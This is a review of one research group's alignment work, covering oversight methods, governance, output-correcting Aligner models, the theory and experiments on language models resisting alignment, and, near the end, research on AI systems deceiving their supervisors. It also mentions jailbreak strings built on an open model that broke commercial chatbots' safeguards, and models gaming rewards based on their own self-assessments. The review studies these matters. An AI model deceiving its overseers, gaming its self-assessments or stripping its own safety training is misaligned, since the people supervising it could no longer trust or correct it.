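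Recursive reward modelling uses each generation of systems to help people evaluate the next. Ji and co-authors give the example of an AI that designs a city. People cannot judge the whole plan, so they train a helper to assess traffic, and other helpers to assess road widths and public transport for the traffic helper. The method assumes that, at every level, evaluating a result is easier than producing it.

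Iterated distillation and amplification starts with a system trained to imitate a person. In the amplification step, the person uses many copies of that system to solve problems too hard for either alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new system to reproduce what the person and the copies achieved together. They then repeat both steps with the new system. Errors must not build up over the rounds. If each round had an independent 95% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through ten rounds would be about 60%.

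Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning tries to remove the system's reason to cheat. A person and a robot share a reward *r* that depends on a parameter θ, which stands for what the person wants. The robot doesn't know θ and has to infer it from the person's behaviour. It chooses its policy π to maximise the expected total under its belief *b*:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{R};\theta)\Big]$$

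where *a^H* and *a^R* are the actions of the person and the robot. Suppose the robot thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20 to the person. Going ahead is worth −5 on average. Asking first is worth 5, because the robot drops the plan if the person dislikes it. Tricking the person into agreeing would gain nothing, as an unwanted plan would still be worth −20. The weak point is the robot's model of human behaviour. If it misreads what people do as evidence of what they want, it can become confident about the wrong θ.

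Debate, recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification rely on judging an answer being easier than producing it. For tasks where it isn't, later versions of the survey cover weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. They find that the strong model does better than the weaker one, but worse than if it had been trained on correct labels. This is hard to check in the most important case, when no person knows the right answer.

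The survey contains far more argument than evidence about these proposals. The original work on debate and iterated amplification tested them only in toy settings. A 2024 debate experiment by Khan and colleagues produced one of the stronger results, finding that more persuasive expert debaters made it easier for non-experts to identify the truth.

### Governance and open models

Ji and co-authors divide governance among three groups. Governments should set safety standards, require developers to register and report on advanced systems, and enforce the rules. Companies should assess risks before development, training and release, then monitor the system in use. Third parties, such as universities and non-profits, should check the companies and advise governments.

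The survey adopts three kinds of audit from Mökander and colleagues. A governance audit examines the company that builds a model, a model audit tests the model before release, and an application audit looks at products built on it. A model could pass a test of its general behaviour and still be unsuitable for a particular use, such as screening benefit claims. As early examples of outside testing, Ji and co-authors mention the evaluation organisation METR's work with the developers of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on those models. Both cases depended on the developer's cooperation, which limits how independent such checks can be.

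The survey also calls for international coordination, because competing countries and companies have reasons to cut corners. It favours agreements that restrain arms races and share the benefits of AI with poorer countries. It cites as precedents the international bodies for climate science, civil aviation and nuclear energy. These bodies do different jobs, from summarising evidence to inspecting facilities, and the survey does not settle which one an AI body should copy.

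The team gave arguments for and against releasing open-source models, whose architecture and weights anyone can download and modify. Open release lets more people find faults and takes power away from a few large laboratories. It also lets people train a model for harmful purposes, and it can endanger closed models too. Researchers used the open model Vicuna to develop strings of text that broke the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. The team tentatively concluded that, in the prevailing view, releasing models posed no significant risk *at present*, but added in the Chinese version that preparations were still necessary.

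That conclusion dates from the time of Llama 2 and Falcon. Since 2025, developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have applied precautionary safeguards to some of their models in case the models could help someone make biological weapons. A developer that releases a model's weights cannot stop others from removing such safeguards. It is less certain how much the models actually help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) found that AI gave no significant benefit to 153 novices attempting a core set of laboratory tasks. But the models in that trial were more than a year old by the end of 2026. The survey's advice to release models in stages, and to test first how easily someone could fine-tune them for misuse, holds up better than its reassuring conclusion.

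### Reception

RICE has spread beyond academic papers. IBM's *What is AI alignment?*, an explainer for a general audience, presents the four objectives as key principles that researchers have "identified". That wording makes them sound more like a discovery than they were, since Ji and co-authors described their broad definition as an explicit choice in a field whose boundaries are open to debate.

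When the team announced the survey on an online forum, one reader called it "pretty good" and "a grab bag of things", and especially praised its short explanations of debate and recursive reward modelling. Conference slides have since quoted the survey's definition of alignment, alongside those of IBM and Wikipedia, as an example of "traditional" alignment research.

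## Correcting outputs, richer feedback and resistance to alignment (2024–2026)

Safe RLHF changes a model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to a model that a company offers only through an online interface. Developers also have to repeat the training for each new model. In 2024 Ji's group tried correcting a model's answers without changing its weights.

### Aligner: a second model as editor

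In *Aligner* (2024), Ji, Boyuan Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to take a question and another model's answer and write a better answer. Ji and Chen were equal first authors. The team gave an oral presentation of the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

Each training example has a question *x*, an original answer *y_o* and a corrected answer *y_c*. The team collected about 27,000 questions and had open models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 answer them. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest, and kept those that were already good enough. People wrote about 27% of the corrections, first writing a harmless answer and then using it to write one that was also helpful.

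The loss is the ordinary one for predicting text, except that the model sees the original answer as well as the question:

$$L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\big]$$

Here μ is the Aligner, with parameters φ. The team first trained it to copy answers unchanged and then to correct them, which worked better than training it on corrections from the start.

Nothing in this loss depends on the weights of the model that wrote *y_o*, known as the upstream model. The Aligner needs only its text, which is why it works with closed models. Ji and colleagues also show that the loss is a sensible one for the two models together. If the upstream model π writes a certain draft with probability 0.2, and the Aligner turns that draft into *y_c* with probability 0.5, the pair produces *y_c* with probability at least 0.1. Other drafts can only add to this. In general, for the combined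 system π′,

$$-\log \pi'(y_c \mid x) \le -\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x) - \log \pi(y_o \mid x)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the Aligner, so reducing the Aligner's loss lowers an upper bound on the whole system's loss.

The team built Aligners with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and tested each on 11 upstream models without retraining it. GPT-4 and human annotators compared the answers before and after correction. The scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons, so a score of 20 could mean 60% wins and 40% losses. For the 7-billion version, averaged over two sets of risky questions, they were:

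| Upstream model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reliability on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +17.5 | +26.9 | −1.2 |
| Claude 2 | +63.9 | +36.2 | +2.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | +36.6 | +58.9 | +11.8 |
| Beaver-7B (trained with Safe RLHF) | +15.4 | +9.0 | +10.3 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | −0.7 | +3.3 | +9.1 |
| Average of all 11 | +21.9 | +23.8 | +4.0 |

The paper's abstract gives a much larger average gain in helpfulness, 68.9%, which matches the average of two other tests, on empathy and dialogue summarisation. In one of the empathy examples, a parent has caught a daughter watching forbidden videos. Alpaca's answer is to take away her tablet, while the Aligner's is a longer, gentler one about open conversation. Many people would prefer the Aligner's answer, but the change is more in manner than in competence.

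Claude 2's large gain in helpfulness probably has a similar explanation. Its original answers to such questions were very short, and correction more than tripled their average length. A judge may favour longer answers. However, the Aligner made Llama2-70B-Chat's answers shorter, and in a check on four models, human ratings were within about four percentage points of GPT-4's.

The Aligner helped little where the upstream model was more capable. It raised GPT-4's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems by 0.11 percentage points. When the team asked GPT-4 to criticise and revise its own answers, helpfulness rose by 26.6, more than with the Aligner, although harmlessness rose by only 15.3.

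Training an Aligner takes little compute because the amount doesn't depend on the size of the upstream model. Ji and colleagues estimate that, for an upstream model with 70 billion parameters, DPO would take 11.25 times the resources of training a 7-billion-parameter Aligner, and RLHF 22.5 times. However, every answer takes more compute, since a second model has to read the first one's output and rewrite it. A 7-billion-parameter Aligner takes about as long to run as a chat model of the same size, and the user sees nothing until the upstream model has finished.

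Developers can avoid that overhead by training the upstream model on the corrections. This is a variant of weak-to-strong generalisation in which the weak model edits the strong model's answers instead of supplying its own. After a 70-billion-parameter model was trained on corrections from a 13-billion-parameter Aligner, its harmlessness improved by 61.6 but its helpfulness by only 8.2. When the team used corrections for RLHF on Alpaca-7B, helpfulness fell by 38.9 because the model became evasive. Ji and colleagues point out that safety is easier to assess than helpfulness, so these results provide little evidence on whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one on difficult work.

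### Stream Aligner: one sentence at a time

*Stream Aligner* (2025), led by Hantao Lou with Ji as second author, reduced the wait by correcting answers one sentence at a time. The upstream model writes a sentence, the small model copies or rewrites it, and the upstream model continues from the corrected text. The training loss is the same as before, except that *y_o* and *y_c* are single sentences and the small model also takes the answer so far as input.

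With models of equal size, Stream Aligner took 80% as long as Aligner per token (a word or piece of a word) and a tenth as long to produce the first token. Correcting early also stops the upstream model from building on a mistake. In mathematics, a 2-billion-parameter Stream Aligner improved Llama3-70B-Instruct about as much as a 70-billion-parameter Aligner did. But Stream Aligner cannot take back a sentence already on the user's screen if a later one shows it was wrong.

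The safety results are less stable than the abstract suggests. It reports gains of 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness for Llama2-70B-Chat after seven rounds of correction, using the same measure of wins minus losses. In six of the seven earlier settings, harmlessness was worse than without correction, by up to 32.7 points. After ten rounds it was 22.2 points better, but the gain in helpfulness had shrunk to 9.9 points, less than half of what the original Aligner achieved. Lou and colleagues attribute the swings to unstable evaluation and the later loss of helpfulness to wordy answers. Whatever the causes, a developer would have to choose the number of rounds carefully.

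### Does alignment last?

An Aligner protects only the people who use it, because it leaves the upstream model unchanged. Training the model itself should give more lasting protection, but researchers had already found that a little further training could make a safe model unsafe again, sometimes even when the new data was harmless. Ji, Wang and colleagues proposed a general explanation for this in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). The paper, which lists Ji first among five equal contributors, won a Best Paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna.

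They propose that aligned models have a property called elasticity, a tendency to return to their pre-training behaviour when trained further. Its first part, resistance, is a pre-trained model's tendency to keep its original output distribution. The second, rebound, means that the more thoroughly a model has been aligned, the faster it moves back when trained in the opposite direction.

#### The theorem

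The argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A good predictor can store text in few bits because likely tokens get short codes. A token with a predicted probability of 1/2 takes one bit, while one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training minimises the average code length, so the better a model compresses a dataset, the better it fits that dataset.

Ji and colleagues consider a large pre-training dataset *D*₁, a small alignment dataset *D*₂ and an even smaller dataset *D*₃ for further training. They ask how γ₁ and γ₂, the normalised compression rates for the first two, change as *D*₃ grows:

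$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\Big(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\Big), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \gg 1, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|} \ll 1$$

The symbol Θ means "of the same order as", ignoring a constant factor. In words, further training changes the fit to the alignment data faster than the fit to the pre-training data, by a factor proportional to the ratio of pre-training data to alignment data.

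Suppose there are 10,000 alignment examples and 10,000 times as much pre-training data, so *k* = 10,000. Adding 100 more examples gives *l* = 0.01. If those 100 examples worsen the fit to the pre-training data by 0.00001 bits per token, they worsen the fit to the alignment data by about 0.1 bits, or 10,000 times as much. With a constant of one-tenth, the loss of fit to the alignment data would be 0.01 bits, or 1,000 times as much as for the pre-training data.

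The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the stiffer one hardly stretches. The amount of data corresponds to stiffness, so most of the stretching happens in the alignment "spring".

#### How far the theory reaches

The proof assumes that the probabilities of different pieces of text follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items have a large share and most have very little. That is plausible for language in general, but the proof also gives all three datasets the same distribution parameters, and safety data full of similar refusals may look quite different from web text. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the theory's main limitation and call for measuring the real distribution.

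The theory also ignores the order of training, which is a more serious simplification in practice. It treats the model as if it had learned from one pool of data, with each dataset weighted by its size. With *k* = 10,000, alignment data would make up about 0.01% of the pool and should hardly affect the model. Real alignment training has a large effect partly because it comes last. Further training comes later still, so order probably matters a great deal for its effect too.

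The sign is also a problem. The normalised rate is a constant minus the code length per token, so shorter codes give a higher value, yet the paper describes lower values as better. In the theorem both rates rise, and the proof uses the formula as written. Taken literally, this means further training improves the fit to both datasets, the opposite of what Ji and colleagues conclude. The comparison of speeds doesn't depend on the sign, but the claim that alignment gets worse does, so only the experiments can support it.

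Even a correct theorem about compression would only partly explain behaviour. Average code length is calculated over every token, but the difference between a refusal and a dangerous answer may depend on the first few. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mostly affects those first tokens. This would also make alignment fragile, but for a reason largely unrelated to the size of the pre-training dataset.

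#### The experiments

To test resistance to alignment, the team fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets and saved each model at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. The second kind of training gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The two losses were sometimes nearly equal, such as 0.1719 and 0.1721, and the largest gap was between 0.2268 and 0.3229.

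The results are very consistent, but the two directions use different target texts. If a model's earlier answers are more predictable, training on them will give a lower loss even if the model has no tendency to return to its earlier state. All the saved versions had also had some fine-tuning, so the test never returned a model to its pre-trained state.

In the more informative rebound experiments, the team trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desirable text, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of undesirable text. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and the other used safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews, and Safe RLHF's cost model scored the answers. Models trained on a larger number of desirable examples started out better but deteriorated faster, and according to the paper they ended up worse. The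 decline slowed after the initial drop.

Rebound also grew with model size and the amount of pre-training data. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' performance dropped faster at first and more slowly later. The team found the same pattern in versions of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. On the film reviews, elasticity also appeared with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and with DPO as the second-stage training method.

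Another possible explanation is that a model trained on more positive reviews is further from negative ones, so its loss on them is higher and the first updates are larger. The updates then shrink as the model learns the new style. This could produce a fast drop and a plateau without any lasting influence from pre-training, though it less easily explains why the models that scored best at first should end up with the lowest scores. The team still saw the effect when they trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second. The effect is therefore not peculiar to positive text, but the model's distance from the new data could still explain it. Further training on neutral text would be a better test, because a model that drifted back towards its pre-training behaviour could not be imitating the new data.

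Ji and colleagues acknowledge that cost kept them from testing elasticity throughout pre-training and alignment, and that they don't know how much data is needed for it to appear or whether it extends to models that handle images. They suggest cleaning the pre-training data to reduce the harmful behaviour a model could return to, but consider this expensive. They also warn that if undoing alignment becomes cheap, releasing model weights will become riskier.

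*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts elasticity as its theoretical basis and extends it from whole datasets to individual training examples. It also defines the compression rate differently, so that a higher value means a better fit. This use of elasticity shows that the idea is useful to other researchers, but it isn't an independent test of the theorem. The evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that small fine-tuned models can lose new behaviour quickly and that the loss was faster in the larger models tested. It doesn't establish that the ratio of pre-training data to alignment data is the cause.

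### Richer feedback and changing values

The group also worked on a problem raised in the survey, that a choice between two answers conveys too little. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024), with Jiayi Zhou and Ji as equal first authors, trained the reward model to write a corrected answer instead of giving a score. Their method rewards tokens up to the point where the original answer departs from the correction, then penalises those that differ. On safety questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a win rate of 81% against its starting point, compared with 60% for ordinary RLHF, and lost much less helpfulness. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), with Ji as one of four equal contributors, kept comparisons but arranged the preference data as a tree. They report that this reduces uncertainty about rewards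 by a factor of up to Θ(log *n* / log log *n*), where *n* is the size of the dataset. For a million examples, the expression is only about 5, ignoring the unknown constant factor.

Ji led the extension to other media. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) collected 200,000 human preferences covering text, images, audio and video, along with written criticisms and suggestions. With this written feedback, agreement between annotators rose from 62.5% to 70.5% on answers about images, but barely changed for text alone, from 73.2% to 74.1%. The team also trained a model to write such feedback and used it to generate improved answers for training. They report an average gain 5.83 times that of ordinary RLHF, but such a ratio can be misleadingly large when the baseline hardly improves. On one video test, for example, DPO added 0.02 points without language feedback and 0.28 with it.

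More detailed feedback still reflects the values of the people who give it. ProgressGym (2024), which Tianyi Qiu led and Ji co-authored, treats moral progress as something a system could learn from history. The worry is that AI systems trained on today's values may help entrench today's moral mistakes. The team used texts from nine centuries to build 18 language models, each representing a historical period. Its three tasks require an algorithm to follow changing values, predict the next change, or manage how people and AI systems influence each other's values. Ordinary alignment methods don't account for change over time, so they cannot be applied to these tasks directly. Deciding what counts as progress is the main difficulty, since a record of how values changed doesn't show which changes were improvements.

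### Deception

In 2025 the group turned to AI systems that mislead the people supervising them. "AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls", a survey led by Boyuan Chen and co-written by Ji, attributes deception to a combination of incentives, capabilities and triggering circumstances. It describes a cycle in which developers find and treat one form of deception, and then new forms emerge. On this view, a single round of safety training is unlikely to be enough.

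"Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring" (2025), with Ji as first author, tries to catch deception while a model is reasoning. The model writes an assessment of whether its reasoning is misleading alongside the reasoning itself, and training uses the assessment as part of the reward. Ji and his co-authors found that this reduced deceptive behaviour by 43.8% on average while preserving task accuracy. More than half of the deception remained, and rewarding a model based on its own assessments creates an incentive for favourable assessments.

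"Debate with Images" (2025) instead has other models debate whether an answer about a picture is deceptive, and requires them to support their claims with visual evidence. The team reports that this brought the verdicts closer to human judgements. The judge can check the part of the picture a debater points to, while the text-only debates in the 2023 survey often gave the judge nothing to check. This helps only when the deception concerns something visible.
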